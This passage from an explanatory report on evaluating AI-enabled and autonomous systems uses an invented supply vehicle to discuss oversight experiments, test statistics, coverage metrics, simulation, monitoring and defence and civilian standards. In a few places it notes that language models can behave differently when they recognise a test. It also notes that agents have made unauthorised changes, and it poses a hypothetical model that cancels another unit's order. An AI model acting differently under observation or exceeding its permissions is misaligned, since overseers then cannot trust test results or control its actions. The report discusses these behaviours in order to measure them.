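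Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the fault).

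Time spent was more informative. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though they probably spent some of the extra time on the repair itself. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a watch reliably indicated success. The Department of Defense's manual calls for physiological assessments of operators, but this result suggests such data cannot replace a count of the faults operators catch.

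The 39 per cent figure is specific to these tasks, since the rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest to 75 per cent on the easiest. Faults were also far more common than they would be in a dependable vehicle, which gave participants more reason to stay alert. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the experimental research on oversight for relying on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

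Participants in this experiment could review the code before handing it over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, so people need to supervise it while it works. The supply vehicle's operator has to supervise during the run, because a review at the depot would come too late to protect the cyclist. This supervision is measured by the share of planted faults that the operator stops before they would cause harm, reported with the number of needless stops on normal runs.

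### Do people and AI do better together?

In the road-safety example, the operator's first decisions were right 75 per cent of the time and the vehicle's advice 80 per cent. If rejecting the advice means making the opposite choice, 170 of her 200 final decisions, or 85 per cent, were right. The team did better than either member alone, which is unusual in published experiments.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

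Teams of people and AI outperformed both the people and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the experiments, which used the same procedure for different tasks, people scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

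The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 results, in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but results varied widely between experiments. The researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

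Test design may account for some of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Teams did somewhat better in studies where participants learned how their decisions turned out, although the evidence is tentative. Operators who have trained with such feedback may therefore outperform the typical participant.

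These averages don't justify removing the supply vehicle's operator. An operator who spoils ten easy decisions and prevents one fatal mistake lowers the team's accuracy but may still be worth having. Testers should run the vehicle with and without its operator and compare the harm caused as well as the deliveries made.

### Too few people, too many cases

Testing AI requires many cases, but people can complete only a few. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems. Software could run the supply vehicle through 10,000 simulated deliveries, while 20 operators supervising 10 each would provide only 200. If the vehicle makes a dangerous choice in one of every 1,000 deliveries on average, there is about an 82 per cent chance that no operator would see it happen.

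Simulated operators would solve this if they behaved like real ones, but Helmer and colleagues say there is no validated way to build them yet. Testers can instead search the simulated deliveries for the vehicle's worst choices and show those to real operators.

That makes better use of each person's time, but people who have seen one planted fault may start looking for the next. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent faults in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a supervisor in service would not have had such a recent warning. Testers should therefore spread the planted faults among many uneventful runs and report separately how each operator handled the first one.

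## How much testing does a number need behind it?

A test score can support claims about future deliveries only if testers did enough runs to rule out luck, the test conditions resembled real use, and the vehicle and its surroundings stay much the same afterwards. Statistics can show how many runs are enough, but only when the other two requirements are met.

### No harm in 100 runs

Suppose a new version of the supply vehicle completes 100 runs without harming anyone. Its true rate of harmful runs could still be above zero. If the chance of harm on each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

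(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 100 harmless runs, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle does harm on no more than about 3 per cent of runs. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, they would need 3,000 harmless runs. One harmful run among the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7 per cent, and the testers would need nearly 160 runs with only one harmful run to bring it back to 3 per cent.

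Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups, though the smaller numbers weaken the claim. If the vehicle met cyclists on only 12 of its 100 runs, it could still harm them in up to 22 per cent of encounters. (The rule of three gives 25 per cent, but it is accurate only for samples larger than about 30.) *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the supply vehicle's only observers stood at the depots, 100 runs with no reported harm would be weak evidence that cyclists were safe.

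Runs must also be independent. Testers learn less from 100 deliveries on one dry afternoon than from 100 spread over a year. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If 100 identical vehicles safely pass the same new road sign, the result is closer to one test of the software than to 100.

### How many miles without a death?

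Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles (40 kilometres) per hour would take about 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

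Other claims need different distances.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

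The second row follows from how much counts vary by chance. For a count of x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. That share falls to 20 per cent at 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would need more miles for the same precision, because deaths would be rarer. The third row allows a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement. Showing that the cars' death rate was only 5 per cent below the human rate would take 215 billion miles.

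Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars caused few enough deaths. Waymo's cars have since driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the first figure, but over several years of service and successive software versions.

In an exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), Koopman calls the RAND work dated because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin adds that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years before RAND did. One limit is that the calculation treats all miles as equally informative, but no amount of driving on sunny suburban streets would show how a car handles a mountain road in snow. The RAND figures are therefore a minimum for a claim based on driving alone.

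Some claims will always need evidence besides testing. Sparrow and colleagues mention that armed forces accept weapons containing explosives when the chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below 1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 million trials without a failure, so engineers rely on analysis instead.

### Does the test resemble real use?

As with the mine-detecting robot, accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises cats more reliably than dogs. A tester who uses mostly pictures of cats measures 94 per cent accuracy, and one who uses mostly pictures of dogs measures 86 per cent. Weighting either tester's results by the real proportions of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7 per cent.

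The supply vehicle's testers can do the same with road conditions. In the invented figures below, too many test runs took place on dry days.

| Condition | Share of test runs | Share of real runs | Harmful runs in this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| Wet day | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Dry night | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| Wet night | 5% | 15% | 30% |

The vehicle does harm on 5.2 per cent of test runs, but would do so on 8.8 per cent of real ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure such mismatches with the total variation distance:

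distance = ½ × sum over all conditions of |share in test − share in real use|

Here the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. A distance of 0 would mean that the test and real use had the same mix of conditions, and 1 would mean that they had no conditions in common. Harm rates in the table differ by at most 28 percentage points between conditions, so the mismatch can change the overall harm rate by at most 0.20 × 28 = 5.6 percentage points.

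Testers rarely know how common each condition is on the real road. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start with a range of assumptions about these shares, update them with whatever observations exist, and report the lowest and highest resulting distances. If the two are far apart, testers need to observe more of the real road before they can say whether the test represents it.

Testing can have a serious gap even when the distance is small. If a school sports day fills the road with children on 1 run in 500 and no test run includes such a day, that omission alone produces a distance of only 0.002.

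Random sampling can't reliably close such gaps because, as Sparrow and colleagues warn, testers are unlikely to know the real distribution of situations, and an enemy can choose which ones the system meets. Suppose the vehicle drives off the road whenever it meets a certain arrangement of traffic cones, which occurs on 1 in 100,000 ordinary runs. In 10,000 random runs, testers would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. An enemy who discovered the weakness could arrange cones that way on every road. Testers should therefore report the worst conditions they found alongside the average, and ask a separate team to try to cause failures.

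### Which combinations have the tests covered?

Coverage metrics measure what a set of tests includes, without needing to know how common each situation is. One method, combinatorial coverage, counts how many combinations of conditions appear at least once. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrate it with four tests of a system that has four two-valued inputs. With the supply vehicle's conditions in place of their letters and numbers, the tests are:

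| Run | Light | Ground | Sky | People near the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | No snow | Clear | Nobody |
| 2 | Day | Snow | Cloudy | Nobody |
| 3 | Day | Snow | Cloudy | Someone |
| 4 | Night | No snow | Clear | Someone |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations. These runs cover 19 of them, or 79 per cent. The missing ones are night with snow, night with cloud, night with nobody near the road, snow under a clear sky, and cloud without snow. A vehicle that performed well on all four runs might still be dazzled by sunlit snow, or brake at night because it wrongly detected a person.

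Two more runs would cover all 24 pairs: one at night with snow, a clear sky and nobody near the road, and one at night with cloud and no snow. The number of pairs stays manageable as the list of conditions grows. Twenty two-valued conditions have over a million complete combinations but only 760 pairs of values, and each run covers 190 of those pairs.

Testing every pair of conditions still leaves many larger combinations untested. The original four runs cover only 15 of the 32 possible combinations of three conditions. Kuhn and colleagues justify the focus on pairs by citing studies in which one or two inputs caused most software failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. Those studies are weaker evidence for machine learning, where a model can pass on one snowy image and fail on another that looks almost the same. Testers should therefore run each combination several times.

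Large test sets are not necessarily thorough. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests missed at least one combination of values for 18 per cent of the pairs of variables. Tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered an average of 78.6 per cent of pairs and 57 per cent of three-way combinations.

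Coverage also depends on someone having listed the right conditions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two earlier metrics that can help check the list. The first measures how much of the intended operating conditions a set of recorded scenarios covers, and the second measures how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios. If 8 per cent of the supply vehicle's logged driving fits no category, the testers' catalogue is incomplete.

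### How far are the tests from the training data?

Testers can also compare the test data with the data that developers used for training. A model may do well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, calculate:

uncovered share = combinations in the test data but not in the training data / all combinations in the test data

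Researchers trained a neural network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 75 per cent at 30 degrees and 17 per cent at 90 degrees. The researchers described each image by four properties, including the digit and how dark the image was, and checked whether every pair of its values had appeared together in a training image. At 30 degrees, the network correctly read 76 per cent of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training and 51 per cent of the others. At 45 degrees, those figures were 49 and 18 per cent.

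This is useful for finding hard tests, but coverage did not guarantee good results. At 90 degrees, the network read only 21 per cent of the covered images correctly. The metric also depended on the choice of properties. When Cody and colleagues left out the one property sensitive to rotation, coverage did not correlate with error. Testers who don't suspect that rotation matters could measure high coverage and miss the problem.

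The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems tells operational testers to define when a test is adequate. Its examples include the similarity between test and training data and how closely the combinations in a dataset match those in the field, but it does not set a value for either.

### Tests that the developer has not seen

Even a varied test can give a misleadingly good score if developers use it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 versions of the supply vehicle's software, each of which causes harm on 3 per cent of runs. Any one version has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without harm, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 62 per cent. If the developers then present a version because it passed, its 100 harmless runs no longer support the 3 per cent limit. They could test that version fairly with another 100 runs.

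The manual deals with this by requiring two sets of test data. Developers and testers share one set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Testers keep a second, independent set that has no items in common with the developers' data and that the developers never see. This second set must represent real operations, include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and allow for erroneous inputs.

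An independent set becomes less useful each time testers explain a failure to the developers, because the explanation reveals some of the set's contents. The developers may then fix that example without fixing the underlying weakness. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time. Testers should also retire the examples they have disclosed.

### When a system recognises the test

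A system can respond to signs of a test even when the test data is kept secret. A vision component might learn that dummies on the test range always wear the same orange overalls, and then detect the dummies more reliably than it detects villagers. Language models can pick up subtler clues. Some write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. Researchers have found that this can change how a model behaves, although the effect varies between models and tests.

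Testers can measure the effect by writing two equally difficult versions of each task, only one of which contains obvious signs of a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 4 of 200 runs with the signs and 18 of 200 without them. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments, so testers should base any claim about real use on the 9 per cent rate rather than the 2 per cent rate. Searching the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test is less reliable, because a model's written reasoning does not always include what influenced its behaviour.

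### What simulation can add

A simulator can run more deliveries than any test range and include dangerous situations without risk. After a million simulated runs without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per million, but only for the rate of harm in the simulator. Suppose the real road has black ice on 1 run in 1,000, the simulator has none, and the vehicle does harm on half of the icy runs. The real rate of harm is then at least 500 per million.

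Testers therefore have to validate the simulator by reproducing real runs in it and comparing the results. If the simulated vehicle stops within half a metre of where the real one stopped on dry roads but 6 metres away on wet roads, they can use the simulator only for dry roads. The manual requires a formal check of how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment. Simulations of serious accidents are the hardest to check because testers have few real accidents to compare them with.

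How realistic a simulation must be depends on what is being tested. Sparrow and colleagues think a crude weather model can be good enough for studying decisions, as long as the simulated sensor data are in the format the perception software expects. That would be reasonable for testing how the vehicle chooses a route in reported fog, but not for testing whether its cameras can find a person in fog.

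When AI generates the simulation, individual runs may also show impossible events. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a coverage score for generated driving simulations that records whether each outcome is valid as test evidence. It also records the road conditions, the interaction between road users, the risk, the car's behaviour and the type of failure. If a simulated cyclist vanishes just before a collision, for example, testers should not count the run as a near miss or a success.

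Simulators are also good for finding the conditions under which a system changes its decision. Sparrow and colleagues describe early work, including a tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that concentrates tests where a small change in the input produces a large change in behaviour. Suppose the supply vehicle pulls out round the van when an oncoming car is 200 metres away, but waits when it is 20 metres away. Testers could keep testing the midpoint of the remaining interval and find the switching distance to within a metre in 8 runs, instead of the 180 or so needed to test at every metre. They could then check whether pulling out just beyond that distance is safe.

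Halving the interval assumes there is only one switching point. Some failures may occupy a small region surrounded by good behaviour, and Sparrow and colleagues know of no general theory that predicts where unexpected behaviour will appear. Testers also can't use the share of failures in such a search as the failure rate in real use, because the search is designed to focus on difficult cases.

### When a score goes out of date

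Road conditions can change while the vehicle stays the same. Suppose winter raises the share of wet nights from 15 to 35 per cent of real runs and lowers the share of dry days from 40 to 20 per cent. The vehicle would then do harm on 14.4 per cent of runs instead of 8.8. Testers could calculate this from their existing results, because the rate of harm in each condition is unchanged. If the villagers all bought electric scooters that the vision component had never seen, those rates would change too, and the testers would need new runs.

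After a software update, the new version strictly has no test record, even though the road is the same. Repeating every test after every update would be slow, so testers can replay recorded scenes through both versions and compare their decisions. If the versions differ in 200 of 10,000 scenes, people can review all 200. If they agree on all 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate of disagreement in similar scenes. But a replay can't show what would have happened after a different decision, and it covers only situations in the recordings. A replay without school buses would have missed the problem in the Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses.

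A system that keeps learning in service could change every day. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting it learn but not act on what it has learned until people have examined the changes.

The manual requires programmes to monitor systems after release and to decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers must support timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version.

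Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. Each month, testers could calculate the total variation distance between the conditions the vehicle encountered and those in its tests, which doesn't require checking whether its decisions were right. They could also count events such as hard braking, near misses and operator takeovers. Neither measure reveals errors that the log doesn't record, such as passing a person without detecting them, so people also need to check a sample of the recordings against ground truth.

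Suppose reviewers pick out 50 people in the recordings each week, and the vision component normally misses 5 per cent of them. An alarm set to sound at 7 or more misses would go off by chance about once in 85 weeks. If the miss rate rose to 15 per cent, the alarm would have a 64 per cent chance of sounding in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within two. Checking more people each week would detect the change sooner, but it would add to the cost of review for as long as the vehicle is in service.

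## Which metrics have been codified, and what is missing?

The supply vehicle's testers chose most of their own measures and limits, including the 1.5-metre gap and the weekly alarm for missed people. An official text could have set the definition, procedure and threshold for each measure. Existing texts on AI often define model metrics but seldom set thresholds for them. They give no definition, procedure or threshold for measuring most decisions.

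### How the Pentagon recognised the gap

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses argued in 2018 that testers could not verify a machine's decisions from mission results, and in 2020 they proposed measures for different kinds of decision. Official practice changed more slowly. In 2023, a National Academies committee reviewing AI testing in the US Air Force found that testers relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or for measuring how well people and AI systems work together. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI.

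The committee judged that most of the projects it reviewed had followed sound commercial practice, but that their ad hoc testing methods were inconsistent and would not scale. It also found that the Air Force's AI work had concentrated on computer vision and language, and had not yet fully addressed how to test whole systems. It recommended standard protocols for assessing the main risks of AI.

DOT&E acknowledged the same need. In the briefing *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander (2023), the office's chief learning and AI officer, listed "policies, standards, metrics, and a risk-based framework" among the things the office planned to develop. One of its research priorities was new metrics for the ethical, responsible and accountable use of AI. The office planned to try out its ideas on cases including a robotic combat vehicle and uncrewed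 underwater vehicles. According to the briefing, the main risk of delay was that the armed forces would field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests.

Measures of the human role were also unsettled. An abstract published by the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA, 2023) describes situation awareness as a common requirement for systems under test. Yet operational testing had no single standard method or metric for it, so programmes measured it in varied and sometimes poor ways.

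### What the manual fixes and what it leaves open

In December 2024, DOT&E issued DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2024), for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its instructions are binding, although DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees. The table shows what the manual specifies and what it leaves to each programme.

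| Subject | What the manual fixes | What each programme decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall | A definition of each | The dataset and the required values |
| Other model metrics | The test strategy must explain how the programme will derive them | Which ones to use, and their formulas |
| Test data | Testers must keep an independent set that developers never see | The size of the set and most of its contents |
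| Unintended tasks | Testers must evaluate how often the system performs them | What counts as one, and what to divide the count by |
| System safety | The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating it | The measures and limits |
| Human-machine team | A list of topics, such as whether users can predict the system's actions | The measures and limits |
| Ethical principles | Testers must evaluate five of them | How to measure them, with the help of a separate toolkit |

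Even the three named model metrics are not strictly compulsory. The manual requires test strategies to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall", so a programme could argue that other metrics suit its system better. That flexibility is reasonable for a component that estimates distances, because precision and recall measure how well a model assigns labels. But two programmes can then both follow the manual without reporting any of the same metrics.

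The entry on unintended tasks comes closest to a decision metric. Suppose the supply vehicle drives along the pavement on 10 of its 100 runs. One tester counts 10 unintended tasks because nobody meant the vehicle to use the pavement. Another counts none because the vehicle's only task was to deliver the pallets, and it attempted no other. A third considers only the 25 runs on which something blocked the lane, and reports a rate of 40 per cent. The manual gives no basis for choosing between these results.

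The manual does more to ensure that testers record harms. They must evaluate the consequences of potential errors and document unexpected outcomes and emergent behaviour (patterns of action that nobody programmed). Testers who see the vehicle block the ambulance station should therefore record it. But the manual does not require them to calculate a rate from these records or report it beside the mission score.

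The five ethical principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The manual's definition of "governable" includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which covers much of the harm outside the objective. It also includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The manual gives no measure for either ability. Testers could measure the second by ordering the vehicle to stop 100 times and recording how long each stop takes. The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences is harder to test, because someone has to decide which consequences were unintended and which of those the vehicle could have foreseen.

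### What the guidebooks add

The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks offer many more metrics, but both are advisory. The guidebook on autonomy states that it is "not a directive" and that choosing metrics for AI models can be complex and depends on context.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI matches metrics to types of machine learning. For a component that estimates a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, it lists several ways to summarise the errors. The choice of summary can change which component scores better. Suppose one component's estimates are off by 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres, and another's are off by 4 metres each time. The first has the smaller average error, 3 metres against 4. The second has the smaller average squared error, 16 against 21, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The second also has the smaller maximum error, 4 metres against 9.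 A vehicle that must not hit anyone probably needs the second component, but a programme that reported only average error would choose the first.

The guidebook warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none. It tells testers to find out which metrics the developers used in training, how they divided the data, and which other measures matter in operations. Program officials and subject-matter experts should then check that the metrics fit the mission's goals and constraints.

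The guidebook's advice on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a sequence of choices through rewards and penalties, is less satisfactory. It calls the reward function the natural metric for such a model, on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward. This is circular when it comes to measuring harm. If the developers of a route planner reward deliveries but forget to penalize danger to cyclists, a score based on the same reward will also leave out that danger.

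Testers have good reason to score a model on something other than its reward, because they can often use measures that would not work as rewards. A panel of experts could review 200 of the planner's decisions, but not the millions it makes in training. Testers can also use a set of rules to check whether the planner behaves well in ways its developers did not train for, but only while the rules stay secret.

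Reward functions can also discount later rewards, and the guidebook notes that the discount factor changes how much these count relative to immediate ones. If the planner discounts by 10 per cent a minute, a harm that occurs an hour later has less than 0.2 per cent of its full weight. If the vehicle left a gate open and cattle escaped an hour later, the escape would barely change the vehicle's score.

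Department policy requires that models go through verification, validation and accreditation. Roughly, verification checks that developers built the model correctly, validation checks that it suits its intended use, and accreditation is official approval for that use. The guidebook, which appeared in February 2025, reports that nobody had published procedures or standards for doing this with machine-learning models. It also warns that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. Testers then cannot calculate the model's accuracy, even though the manual defines that metric.

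The autonomy guidebook suggests that testers count "incorrect decisions", along with major failures, minor failures and losses of control, and plot how each changes as the system improves. Engineers already plot breakdowns this way, on reliability growth curves. Suppose the supply vehicle makes 20 incorrect decisions per 100 runs after 100 runs of testing and repair, and 10 per 100 after 400 runs. If the rate keeps halving each time the total number of runs quadruples, it should reach 5 per 100 after 1,600 runs. A programme could use the curve to estimate when the vehicle will be ready.

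The forecast is useful only if the testers keep to one definition of an incorrect decision, and the guidebook does not give one there. A team that counted only decisions that led to damage might start at 2 per 100 instead of 20. If the team narrowed its definition halfway through, the rate would appear to improve even if the vehicle's decisions had not. The guidebook adds that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment, so the effect of a dry summer could also be mistaken for an improvement in the vehicle.

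The guidebook also suggests taking thresholds from human proficiency standards. Armed forces already have these for many of the jobs involved, and testers could require the machine to meet or exceed them. For example, an army that certifies lorry drivers has either set a minimum distance for passing pedestrians or has instructors who can judge when a driver passes too closely. The guidebook notes, however, that a relevant human standard may not exist and that some standards depend on expert interpretation. Its tools for applying them were still in development.

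The guidebook also proposes certifying a system task by task, as armies do with trainees. The supply vehicle might be approved first for open roads in daylight, and only later for villages. A system would not be approved for any task on which it had not proved trustworthy, and safety is one of the possible measures. This limits the harm an untested decision can do, but each programme still has to define the tasks, the measures and the passing score.

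### Which systems do these documents leave out?

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, because testing methods for that are the most mature. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a system to choose a sequence of actions, and generative AI includes the language models that run most software agents. The manual is therefore more useful for components that label things, such as vision components, than for those that choose what to do.

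The guidebooks' limited scope widens this gap. The AI guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The autonomy guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes business systems and decision aids that do not.

Suppose the depot uses a language model to order medical stores, and the model cancels another unit's order to fill its own. It has completed its task but harmed the other unit, much like the office agents that made unauthorised changes in experiments. The manual does not apply because the model is generative AI, and the autonomy guidebook does not apply because the model has no physical body. The AI guidebook's general advice would still help, but the guidebook has no metric for this kind of harm.

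The boundary is not entirely consistent, because the manual excludes generative AI but tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. If a system mixes the two kinds of AI, such as a vehicle with an ordinary vision component and a language model for talking to its operator, testers have to work out for themselves which requirements apply to each part.

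DOT&E promised in the 2024 manual to update it once methods for the excluded types mature. The office now has fewer people to do this, because the Secretary of Defense ordered it in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the department to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Such a framework could make model metrics more comparable, but it would not by itself define what counts as a bad decision by a whole vehicle.

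### Standards and laws beyond defence

Civilian standards bodies have gone further in defining model metrics. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, sets out how to measure and compare the performance of classification models. A buyer who specifies it can expect suppliers to calculate precision the same way. However, it does not set a minimum precision, and it covers the labels a model assigns, not the actions that follow from them.

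ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is broader and less exact. It extends a general model of software quality to AI and defines qualities such as robustness, user controllability and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks. These qualities can cover effects on the villagers along the supply vehicle's route, but they are not formulas, so two testers could agree that the vehicle should mitigate risks to society and still measure quite different things.

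The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide to managing AI's risks. Organisations that use it are meant to identify possible harms to people, communities and the environment, and then choose suitable metrics. The framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. An organisation that follows it well should end up with a list of harms and a measure for each, but another organisation's list may be very different.

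Tests for physical robots are an example of a full procedure. ASTM International, another standards body, publishes methods for testing emergency-response robots, and NIST helped develop many of these methods. One test specifies the hurdles a robot must cross and how to count its successful attempts. Any laboratory can build the same course, and buyers decide what score they need. But people remotely control many of these robots, so the tests mostly measure what the machine can physically do under an operator's control. They are not designed to test whether a robot would choose to cross a hurdle when someone was lying behind it.

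For cars, the best-known standard from the engineering society SAE International is J3016, which defines six levels of driving automation. The levels describe how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the car and the driver. They do not measure how well the car drives, so a Level 4 robotaxi stays at Level 4 even if it passes a stopped school bus.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare which accuracy metrics they use and the levels their systems reach. The article doesn't specify the metrics or the levels, but directs the European Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 also requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and to manage risks to health, safety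 and fundamental rights. Defining metrics in advance prevents providers from picking a flattering one after seeing the results. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves cars largely to separate vehicle laws, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the supply vehicle or a robotaxi.

United Nations Regulation No. 157 shows that a regulator can codify a decision metric completely. In force since 2021, it covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It deals with the case in which a slower vehicle cuts in. Provided that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever:

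time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula is based on the distance the automated car needs to brake. If the car is closing on another vehicle at 10 metres per second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 metres to lose that extra speed. A delay of 0.35 seconds before full braking adds 3.5 metres. The car is therefore expected to avoid hitting the other vehicle if that vehicle enters the lane more than about 11.8 metres ahead, a time to collision of 1.18 seconds.

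The regulation also sets minimum following distances. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. Test authorities check such behaviour on a track before they approve the car, and the result does not depend on whether the car reaches its destination on time.

It can be this exact because a motorway lane has only a few common dangers and physics determines how quickly a car can stop. The approach would also work for some of the supply vehicle's choices, such as how much room to leave when it pulls out. It would be harder to use for choosing between waiting and taking the farm track, because that choice depends on what the stores are for and how badly the hospital needs them. The United States, where Waymo and Cruise had their school-bus and pedestrian incidents, does not apply the UN rules.

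The table compares these texts. UL 4600 is the safety standard that calls for an argued safety case supported by performance indicators.

| Text | Definition | Procedure | Threshold | Decisions or harm outside the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual 5000.101 | Accuracy, precision and recall | Partly, mainly for test data | No | Requires testers to evaluate unintended tasks and safety, without defining a metric |
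| Department of Defense guidebook on AI | Many model metrics | Advice only | No | Advises checking that metrics fit the mission's constraints |
| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy | Names metrics, mostly without formulas | Advice only | No | Suggests counting incorrect decisions and analysing hazards |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Metrics for classification | Yes, for comparing models | No | No |
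| ISO/IEC 25059 | Qualities, not formulas | No | No | Includes societal and ethical risk as a heading |
| NIST risk framework | No | General process | No | Asks organisations to identify harms and choose measures |
| ASTM tests for response robots | Yes | Yes | Buyer decides | Mostly physical abilities |
| SAE J3016 | Levels of automation, not performance | No | No | No |
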